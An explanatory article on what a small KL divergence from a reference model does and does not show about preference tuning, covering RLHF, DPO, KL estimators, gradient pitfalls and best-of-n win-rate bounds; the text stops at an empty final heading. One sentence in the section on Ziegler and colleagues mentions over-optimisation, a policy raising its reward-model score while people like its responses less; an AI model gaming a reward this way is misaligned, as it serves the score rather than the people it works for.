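# Does a small KL divergence from the base model mean that fine-tuning failed to capture human preferences?

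## KL divergence, preference tuning and the claim in question

In preference tuning, developers adjust a language model so that its responses come closer to what people prefer. Most methods also keep the model near its starting point. Developers usually measure how far it moves with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the starting model's, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the tuned model's own responses. When the KL divergence is small, some developers conclude that the model learned little about human preferences, while others conclude that it learned them and kept most of its existing abilities.

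### From pretraining to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Pretraining fits the probabilities to a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and the numbering of calendar years, while Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

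Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next: developers train the pretrained model to imitate example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the best-known version of the whole recipe. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, and called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the SFT stage, which used some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and from these rankings, over some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. The scores have a definite meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about how people choose between two responses A and B:

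$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means judgements are evenly split, and a gap of 1 means 73% favour the higher-scoring response.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy, the model being trained, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage.

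### The objective and its exact solution

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a whole response, and the KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. In practice developers also average the KL over a set of prompts. The KL is zero only when each response has the same probability under both models.

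Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this penalty to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and gave several reasons for it. The penalty keeps responses varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, since a policy that strays too far can keep raising its score while people like its responses less (over-optimisation). And when the task was to continue a text in a given style, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. For those tasks, staying close to the reference was therefore part of what the team wanted. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026. It is less standard when a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that developers of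 reasoning models often dropped it.

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z(x) makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. Ideal tuning therefore reweights the reference model's distribution over responses. For any two responses, the log odds under π\* are the reference model's log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

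Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward, which comes out as β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses, so they could put the expression straight into the Bradley–Terry model and train on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

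$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this loss, *y_w* is the response people preferred, *y_l* is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. Training averages the loss over the data. The loss has no explicit KL penalty, but it still contains β and the reference model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence of the two methods as depending on an implicit assumption, so it is safer to say that they share a target than that they produce the same model.

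A two-response case makes the quantities concrete. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy model that produces one of two outcomes with equal probability, with reward 1 for one and 0 for the other. Call them A and B. The reward gap is 1, so under Bradley–Terry 73% of people prefer A. With β = 1 the ideal policy gives A with odds of *e* to 1, or 73.1% of the time, and

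$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.731 \ln\frac{0.731}{0.5} + 0.269 \ln\frac{0.269}{0.5} \approx 0.11 \text{ nats}$$

The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to *e*¹⁰ to 1. The policy now gives A more than 99.9% of the time, and the KL is 0.69 nats. A policy that always answers A has a KL of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for any policy that favours A. In this example, the policy can therefore go from choosing at random to always answering A with a KL of less than one nat.

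*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives a general limit from the same objective. The ideal policy must score at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so its KL is at most its gain in expected reward divided by β. In the example with β = 1, the gain is 0.23 and the KL is 0.11. A large β alone can therefore keep the KL small, even when there is plenty of reward to gain. The limit holds only for the ideal policy, and a trained policy can exceed it when training runs too long.

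### Which model is the "base model"?

When people say that a tuned model stayed close to the base model, they may mean the pretrained model or the SFT model. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2 as the reference model for summarisation, but for the style tasks they used a GPT-2 that they had first fine-tuned on a collection of books. Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues did too, and when they had no SFT model, they trained a substitute on the preferred responses. The SFT model is the usual choice today, although Lambert adds that the reference can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Some runs have no SFT stage. Lambert shows one that applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with β = 0, and the KL logged in that run does measure distance from the pretrained model.

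The meaning of the claim depends on which model counts as the base. A small KL from the pretrained model would mean that all the tuning together barely changed the model's responses. A small KL from the SFT model means only that the preference stage changed them little, and SFT may already have produced much of what people wanted. These two baselines are easy to confuse in the InstructGPT results. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, but that win rate reflects both SFT and RLHF, while the KL penalty applied only to RLHF. The win rate and the KL need to be measured against the same model, or RLHF will get credit for the effect of both stages.

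What a small KL means also depends on the reference model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, point out that some developers tune a distilled model, a smaller one trained to copy a larger one, and use it as the reference. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviours. If a desirable response is among them, the reference gives it a probability near zero, and the KL penalty for producing it can outweigh any reward. In their experiments with the SmolLM2 family of small models, tuning after distillation gave lower reward than tuning before it. A policy that stays close to a reference without the wanted behaviour has failed to acquire it, but a small change may be enough if the reference already shows that behaviour fairly often.

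### Two readings of a small KL

Engineers who monitor RLHF runs often treat a KL that stays low as a warning that the policy is learning little, or that β is too high. A tutorial by wanshuiyin lists "KL collapse", with the policy stuck, among the ways a run can fail, and an exercise in 1cademy's *Diagnosing Training Issues with Policy Divergence* has students connect a consistently low divergence penalty with a model's failure to produce novel, helpful responses. Neither offers experimental evidence. The warning is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it is true when the KL is exactly zero, because the policy is then the reference model and its fit to preferences cannot have changed. A low KL is a reason to look at other measurements, but concluding that fine-tuning failed to capture human preferences also requires an argument that a real gain in preference would have produced a larger KL.

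Beirami and colleagues take the opposite view, that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the tuned model largely keeps the reference model's capabilities. They explain that tuning methods are usually compared by plotting expected reward or win rate against KL, and the better method scores higher at the same KL. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, von Csefalvay likewise says the goal is high reward with low divergence, because drift can destroy abilities the model had before.

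One camp uses KL divergence to measure how much a policy has gained from tuning, and the other uses it to measure how much the policy has lost. Both can be right about the same run, since a policy identical to the base model has kept all its abilities and learned nothing. Beirami and colleagues do not suggest that a small KL is enough without the reward. The camps disagree about whether a policy can gain much in preference while staying close to the base model, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a gain.

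### Three meanings of preference fit

The most common measure is win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the tuned model's response to another model's response to the same prompt. Disagreement among judges limits how high the win rate can be. The contractors who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, so no model could have pleased all of them in every comparison. The contractors were also not a representative sample of humanity, and Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

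Expected reward is the average score from the reward model. It reflects how strongly people prefer a response, which a win rate does only partly. Suppose a policy gains 1 point of reward over the reference model on nine prompts out of ten and loses 10 points on the tenth. Under Bradley–Terry, it wins about 66% of comparisons with the reference model, but its average reward is 0.1 points lower.

Another test is whether the model's responses divide as people's opinions do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this distributional pluralism, meaning that the model should reproduce the relative frequencies of responses in a stated human population. A model that nearly always gives one answer passes this test where people agree. But if people split 70 to 30, a model that splits 90 to 10 fails, though it may well win more comparisons. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show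 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, maximising reward with no penalty produces a model that gives the first response every time.

The toy case shows how the three differ. The table also includes a version where the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. In every row, 73% of people prefer A, and identical responses count as half a win in the win rate.

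| Reference model gives A | β | Tuned model gives A | KL (nats) | Win rate against reference | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 55% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.69 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 53% | 0.13 |

The policy in the second row has the highest win rate and expected reward of the three, and also the largest KL. The policy in the first row matches the spread of opinion exactly, with less than a sixth of that KL. The policy in the third row has the smallest KL, yet it gives the majority's choice less than a quarter of the time.

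The third row is an instance of what Xiao and colleagues call algorithmic bias. They show that, for two responses, the tuned model's split of probability is the reference model's split multiplied by the reward model's and rescaled. With an accurate reward model, the tuned model therefore matches opinion when β = 1 and the reference model splits its probability evenly, which reference models rarely do. When the team sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model very often put nearly all the probability on one of the pair, perhaps because the responses differed in length, while the reward model's preferences were far less extreme. Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a term that favours variety. It reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's split and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, a smaller model. Both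 comparisons were with a reward model, so they are not direct evidence of how well the tuned model matches a surveyed population.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the answers of nine models, some only pretrained and some tuned on human feedback, with those of US survey respondents. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to train a model to match a distribution of human values, so there is much more evidence on how tuning affects win rate and reward than on how well it can match that distribution. Matching the distribution is also not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

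## What a reported KL figure does and does not measure

A reported KL figure depends on the measurement method, so two teams could correctly report 0.05 nats and 10 nats for the same tuned model.

### Tokens, responses and prompts

A team can report the KL of whole responses or divide it by the number of tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the relation between the two:

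$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. A KL of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response. The tuned model then makes a typical token it generates about 5% more likely than the reference model does, and a typical whole response about 22,000 times more likely. At the same rate, a 20-token answer has a KL of 1 nat and a 2,000-token answer has a KL of 100 nats.

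Even a per-token KL figure is ambiguous, because it depends on how the average is taken. Suppose a 10-token response and a 990-token response each have a log-ratio of 1 nat. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives about 0.05 nats per token, while dividing the total of 2 nats by 1,000 tokens gives 0.002. Either average can also be small when there is a large change on a few tokens.

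The name of a logged KL metric often doesn't show whether the figure is per token or summed over the response. Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer* describes the penalty in its code for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, as β times the per-token KL summed over the response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the "kl" metric for GRPO, a newer algorithm, as an average "calculated on completions", which fits either unit. Some metrics with KL in their names don't involve the reference model. In RLinf's *Training Metrics*, "approx_kl" compares the policy before and after an update, so it can stay tiny at every step while the policy moves far from the reference model.

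Developers then average the KL over prompts, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes. Suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous requests. The reference model refuses them once in 150 times, the tuned model refuses them every time in the same words, and nothing else changes. The KL on the dangerous prompts is ln 150, or about 5 nats, so the average over all prompts is about 0.05 nats. That average is close to zero even though the model has learned exactly what its developers wanted. On a test set with no dangerous requests, the KL would be zero.

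### Which model supplies the samples

KL is not symmetric. The usual figure averages over the tuned model's responses, but one can also average over the reference model's, which gives KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse direction. Suppose tuning cuts a behaviour from 50% of responses to 0.1%, and the two models differ in no other way. The two directions give

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.5} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

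$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.76$$

The usual direction of KL divergence weights each log-ratio by how often the tuned model produces the response, so a behaviour that fine-tuning has nearly eliminated hardly counts. The reverse direction weights by the base model's frequency, so if the base model produced that behaviour half the time, it gets a weight of one half.

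| Change in how often the behaviour appears | KL from the tuned model's samples (nats) | KL from the reference model's samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 50% to 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The usual KL cannot exceed ln 2 however thoroughly tuning removes this behaviour, while the KL in the reverse direction grows without limit. The usual KL is equally low whether tuning has satisfied people by removing something they disliked or has removed a useful ability. A low KL in the usual direction is therefore a weak guarantee that abilities have survived, and Lambert describes a predictor of forgetting that uses the reverse direction.

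Researchers use "reverse KL" for both directions of the divergence. Lambert and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties in reinforcement learning, use it for the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), while Tang and Munos use it for KL(π_ref‖π). Readers therefore need the formula, or a statement of which model supplied the samples, to tell which direction a paper measured.

### Estimating the value

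Nobody can compute the exact KL between two modern language models, because the definition sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Developers therefore estimate the KL by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. This log-ratio is negative for sampled responses that are less likely under the policy than under the reference model. With few samples, the estimate can therefore be negative, although the true KL never is.

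*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compared three estimators, now known as k1, k2 and k3, on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL is known. Below, *r* is π_ref(y)/π(y), where *y* is sampled from the policy π, and the bias and standard deviation are given as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Formula | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 |
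|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.70 |

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, but large positive and negative values have to cancel in the average. The second, k2, uses the squared log-ratio, so every sample is positive, and the result is close to the KL when the two models are close. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so it adds no bias, and it tends to offset the swings in k1. Since log r is never more than r − 1, k3 is never negative. At a true KL of 0.005, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it takes 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3, so k3's advantage is greatest when the KL is small.

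The ranking can reverse when tuning has nearly removed a common behaviour. In the earlier example, where tuning cuts a behaviour from 50% to 0.1%, the policy avoids the behaviour on 999 samples in 1,000. On each of those samples, k1 gives 0.69, k2 gives 0.24 and k3 gives 0.19. On the remaining one, they give −6.2, 19.3 and 493. Averaged over many samples, k1 and k3 both give the true KL of 0.69, while k2 gives 0.26. But a batch of 500 samples has a 61% chance of not containing the behaviour at all, and k3 then gives 0.19, less than a third of the true KL.

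Amini and colleagues found the same problem with a language model. They used DPO to tune a GPT-2 model towards positive film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The KL came to 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Rare negative reviews caused the variation, because the reference model gave them a much higher probability than the tuned model did, which made *r* enormous. The team attributes k3's low average to numerical instability, and found the estimates much less stable for neutral and negative prompts. They applied k3 to whole responses, so their result is mainly a reason not to use it that way. Training code usually applies k3 token by token, where the ratios are less extreme.

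Their own estimator still samples responses from the policy, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' full next-token distributions and adds these up. It is unbiased and never negative, and it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

All of these methods need samples from the model that the definition of KL averages over. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page on one implementation of k3, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from that model. On text from any other source, such as a fixed file of model answers, k3 estimates neither direction of KL.

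### Estimating the gradient

A team can log the KL correctly and still train with the wrong penalty. To limit the KL, a training algorithm needs its gradient, which describes how the KL changes with each of the model's parameters. A small change in a parameter alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Software that differentiates an estimate made from responses it has already drawn captures only the change in the log-ratios.

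Tang and Munos work out the consequences for each estimator when developers add it directly to the loss:

- With k1, the expected gradient is zero, because probabilities must always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and does nothing to hold the policy back. In a small test meant to minimise the KL, it rose instead.
- With k2, the gradient is correct, even though the value is biased.
- With k3, the value is unbiased, but the gradient is that of the reverse direction.

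They add that developers usually apply these losses token by token, which gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response, because each token also affects which tokens come later.

Using k3 in the loss therefore changes the target policy to βπ_ref/(λ − r), as Tang and Munos derive, where *r* here is the reward and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the intended policy at β = 0.1 gives A more than 99.9% of the time, at a KL of 0.69 nats. The policy that k3 produces gives A 95% of the time, at a KL of 0.50 nats. The same β in two papers can therefore correspond to different target policies.

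*A Comedy of Estimators*, from December 2025, tests how much this matters in practice. The researchers trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. They tried both k1 and k3 in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate, and in the reward, where it subtracts β times the estimate from the response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. Both estimators are unbiased in value, so any difference between the runs comes from the gradient.

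| Estimator and place | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower scores than k1 in the reward |

Where k1 in the loss stayed stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as one would expect from a gradient of zero. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss makes the gradient unbiased whichever estimator one uses, and in a further test with Qwen, both versions of this beat k3 in the loss.

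These experiments show that a stated β may not describe the penalty a run had, but they are not evidence about human preferences, because a program checked the answers. If developers put k1 in the loss, they can log an accurate KL even though the penalty has no effect on average. A small KL in that run must then have some other cause, such as a low learning rate or a short run.

Noise in the gradient matters too, not just bias. Amini and colleagues tuned 18 models with k1's correct gradient and 18 with the gradient of their own estimator, using β between 0.01 and 0.1. Tuning with their estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

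The problem does not arise in some recent training recipes for tool-using agents. Lambert notes that the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi K3 recipe has neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

### A large change in length at a similar KL

Even an accurate KL figure may not reflect changes that readers would notice at once. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared several tuning methods on dialogue and summarisation, with Pythia-2.8b after SFT as the reference model. Average response length varied widely between the tuned models, but the estimated KL did not reflect this. Some models tuned with DPO or the related method IPO gave responses nearly twice as long as the reference model's.

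Gui and colleagues suggest two reasons why KL may be a poor guide to such changes. KL is hard to estimate from a limited sample, so the estimates may be wrong, and policies with the same KL can also behave very differently. Suppose the reference model gives a 100-token answer 75% of the time and a 300-token answer 25% of the time, for an average of 150 tokens. A tuned model that always gives the long answer doubles the average length at a KL of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token. A per-token figure is especially poor at showing this change because it divides the KL by the length, which has grown.

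The study used one fairly small model and a simulated judge, so it does not establish how often this happens elsewhere. It still shows that a small difference in KL does not imply a small difference in what people see.

### What must accompany a KL figure

Before anyone can call a KL small, they need to know:

- **Which two models, in which direction.** The phrase "KL from the base model" is too vague to settle either.
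- **The unit and the response lengths.** With the average length for both models, a reader can convert between the two units and see whether length itself has changed.
- **The prompts and the spread across them.** The highest few per cent of prompts can reveal a change that the mean conceals.
- **The estimator, the number of samples and the error.** With 1,000 samples from k1 and a true KL of 0.005 nats, as in Schulman's test, the standard error is about 0.003.
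- **What held the policy in place.** This means β, the estimator in the penalty and where it sits. Ziegler and colleagues, as Lambert recounts, chose a target KL and had a controller adjust β to reach it. In a run like that, a small KL is a setting that the developers chose, so it cannot show how much there was to learn.
- **A measure of preference against the same reference model, on the same prompts.** A KL of 0.69 nats could come from removing a habit that people hated or one that they valued, and only their judgements can tell the two apart.

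## Theory: how large a preference gain a small KL allows

The KL over whole responses, if measured accurately, limits how often people can prefer the tuned model to the reference model, but a small KL still allows a large gain. In principle, a tuned model can win 80% of comparisons with the reference model at a KL of 0.64 nats, which is about 0.003 nats per token over a 200-token response.

The simplest example is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the highest-ranked response. The result is a new policy whose win rate and KL from the reference model are easy to calculate.

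### Best-of-n, step by step

Assume for now that everyone agrees on a single ranking of all responses to a prompt, with no ties. Each response then has a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that rank below it. A response drawn from the reference model is equally likely to land at any percentile.

The n draws are independent, so they all fall below percentile *u* with probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating gives *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, the density of the best draw's percentile. The reference model's density is 1 everywhere, so *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ is also how many times as likely best-of-n is as the reference model to return a response at percentile *u*. Best-of-4, for example, makes the very best responses four times as likely and the median response half as likely, and it almost never returns the worst.

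A response at percentile *u* beats a fresh response from the reference model with probability *u*. The win rate is therefore the winner's average percentile:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Counting gives the same answer. The fresh response and the n candidates are n + 1 draws from one model, each equally likely to be the best, so the fresh response wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

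The KL is the average logarithm of the ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log *u* averages −1/n over those responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same result another way and also gives n − 1 − log n for the KL divergence in the reverse direction.

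| n | Win rate against reference | KL (nats) | KL in the reverse direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 58.8 |

These figures are the same for every prompt and every reference model because they depend only on ranks. The KL in the usual direction stays low because best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely, so no log-ratio can exceed log n. The KL in the reverse direction grows much faster because it includes the poor responses that best-of-n has almost eliminated. Gui and colleagues derive a related quantity, the average change in the log odds of a best-of-n response over a worst-of-n response. For n = 8 it is about 18 nats, although the KL is only 1.2.

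### The highest win rate at each KL

Gui and colleagues then asked whether any other policy could win more often at the same KL. The win rate is the average percentile, so this is the penalised objective from RLHF with the percentile as the reward. Its exact solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, here *e^{cu}*, where *c* is 1/β. Averaging over percentiles gives the theorem:

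$$\text{highest win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{e^c - 1} - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

The first term of the KL is *c* times the win rate. With c = 1, the win rate is 1/(*e* − 1), or 58%, and the KL is 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04 nats. With c = 5, the win rate is 81% and the KL is 4.03 − 3.38 = 0.65 nats. With c = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1 on this percentile scale, the win rate is 90% and the KL is 9.00 − 7.70 = 1.30 nats.

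Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. At the KL of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the KL of best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and by n = 16 the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at n = 2.

The two policies are so close because both reweight responses by an increasing function of the percentile *u*. Best-of-n uses a power, *u*ⁿ⁻¹, and the optimal policy uses an exponential. Near the top of the ranking, log *u* is almost equal to *u* − 1, so *u*ⁿ⁻¹ is almost equal to *e* raised to (n − 1)(*u* − 1), an exponential with c = n − 1. When n is large, nearly all the responses that best-of-n returns come from this region. When n = 2, the shapes differ, but the average percentile is still nearly the same. Best-of-2 multiplies the probability of the worst, median and best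 responses by 0, 1 and 2, while the optimal policy at the same KL multiplies them by 0.26, 0.81 and 2.55.

The optimal policy uses the same *c* for every prompt. A policy that departs further from the reference model on some prompts than on others has a lower win rate for the same average KL. Suppose a policy matches best-of-16 on half the prompts and the reference model on the rest. Its average KL is 0.92 nats and its win rate is 72%. A policy that spread the same KL evenly across prompts could reach 85%.

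### Why the usual formula can overstate the KL

The derivation treated percentiles as continuous, as if no single response had appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, although many papers have used it as the exact value. Mroueh extends the proof to more general rewards and sets of responses, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also lists the expression as a bound.

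Beirami and colleagues show the difference with their two-outcome model, where the reference model gives A and B half the time each and A is better. Best-of-n returns B only when all n draws are B, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL is

$$\log 2 - h\!\left(\frac{1}{2^n}\right), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

As in the earlier version of this example, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 2, the usual formula gives 0.19 nats, but the true value is 0.13. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, but the true value is 0.69. The formula's error grows without limit as n increases.

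The formula's error depends on how probable individual responses are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraphs of free text, where even the likeliest response might have a probability of one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for multiple-choice answers or a stock refusal. For such cases, they propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-n selected. The estimator agrees with the usual formula when that probability is tiny, but when it is large, the estimator levels off near the logarithm of one over the probability, which is log 2 in the example.

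The limit on win rate from Gui and colleagues' theorem still holds after the correction, since ties reduce the win rate as well as the KL. In the two-outcome example, with a tie counted as half a win, best-of-2 wins 62.5% of comparisons at 0.13 nats, while the theorem's maximum at that KL is 64.6%. The win rate in this example cannot exceed 75% for any n, because half the comparisons are between identical responses.

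### How little a very small KL allows

There is also a limit in the other direction. Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh applies to tuned policies, says that for any set of responses S,

$$\left|\pi(S) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

S can stand for any behaviour, such as refusing or answering with a list. At a KL of 0.02 nats the right-hand side is √0.01, so no behaviour's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. A change of almost 10 points is possible if the behaviour starts near 50%, since going from 50% to 60% requires a KL of 0.0201 nats. The largest possible change is smaller when the behaviour is rare under the reference model.

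The inequality also applies to win rates against a fixed opponent, because a win rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. At a KL of 0.02 nats, tuning cannot raise the policy's win rate against a stronger third model by more than 10 points. Against the reference model, the theorem of Gui and colleagues gives a tighter limit on the win rate, roughly one half plus √(KL/6) when the KL is small.

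| KL of whole responses (nats) | Highest win rate against reference | Largest change in any behaviour, by Pinsker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.3% | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54.1% | 7.1 |
| 0.02 | 55.8% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 62.8% | 22 |
| 1 | 86.5% | 71 |

Engineers who take a small KL as a sign that the policy learned little are therefore right when the KL is small enough. At 0.001 nats per response, people can prefer the tuned model only slightly more often than the reference model, whatever the training method. At 1 nat, which many would still call small, the gain can be very large. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the change.

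These limits apply to the KL of a whole response. A KL of 0.02 nats per token over a 200-token response totals 4 nats, so the 10-point limit no longer applies. When the KL is averaged over prompts, the limits apply only to the average change. In the earlier example of a model that learned to refuse dangerous requests, the average KL was 0.05 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in the refusal rate to 16 points. Yet on the dangerous prompts, the refusal rate rose from under 1% to 100%.

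### When people disagree or the reward model is wrong

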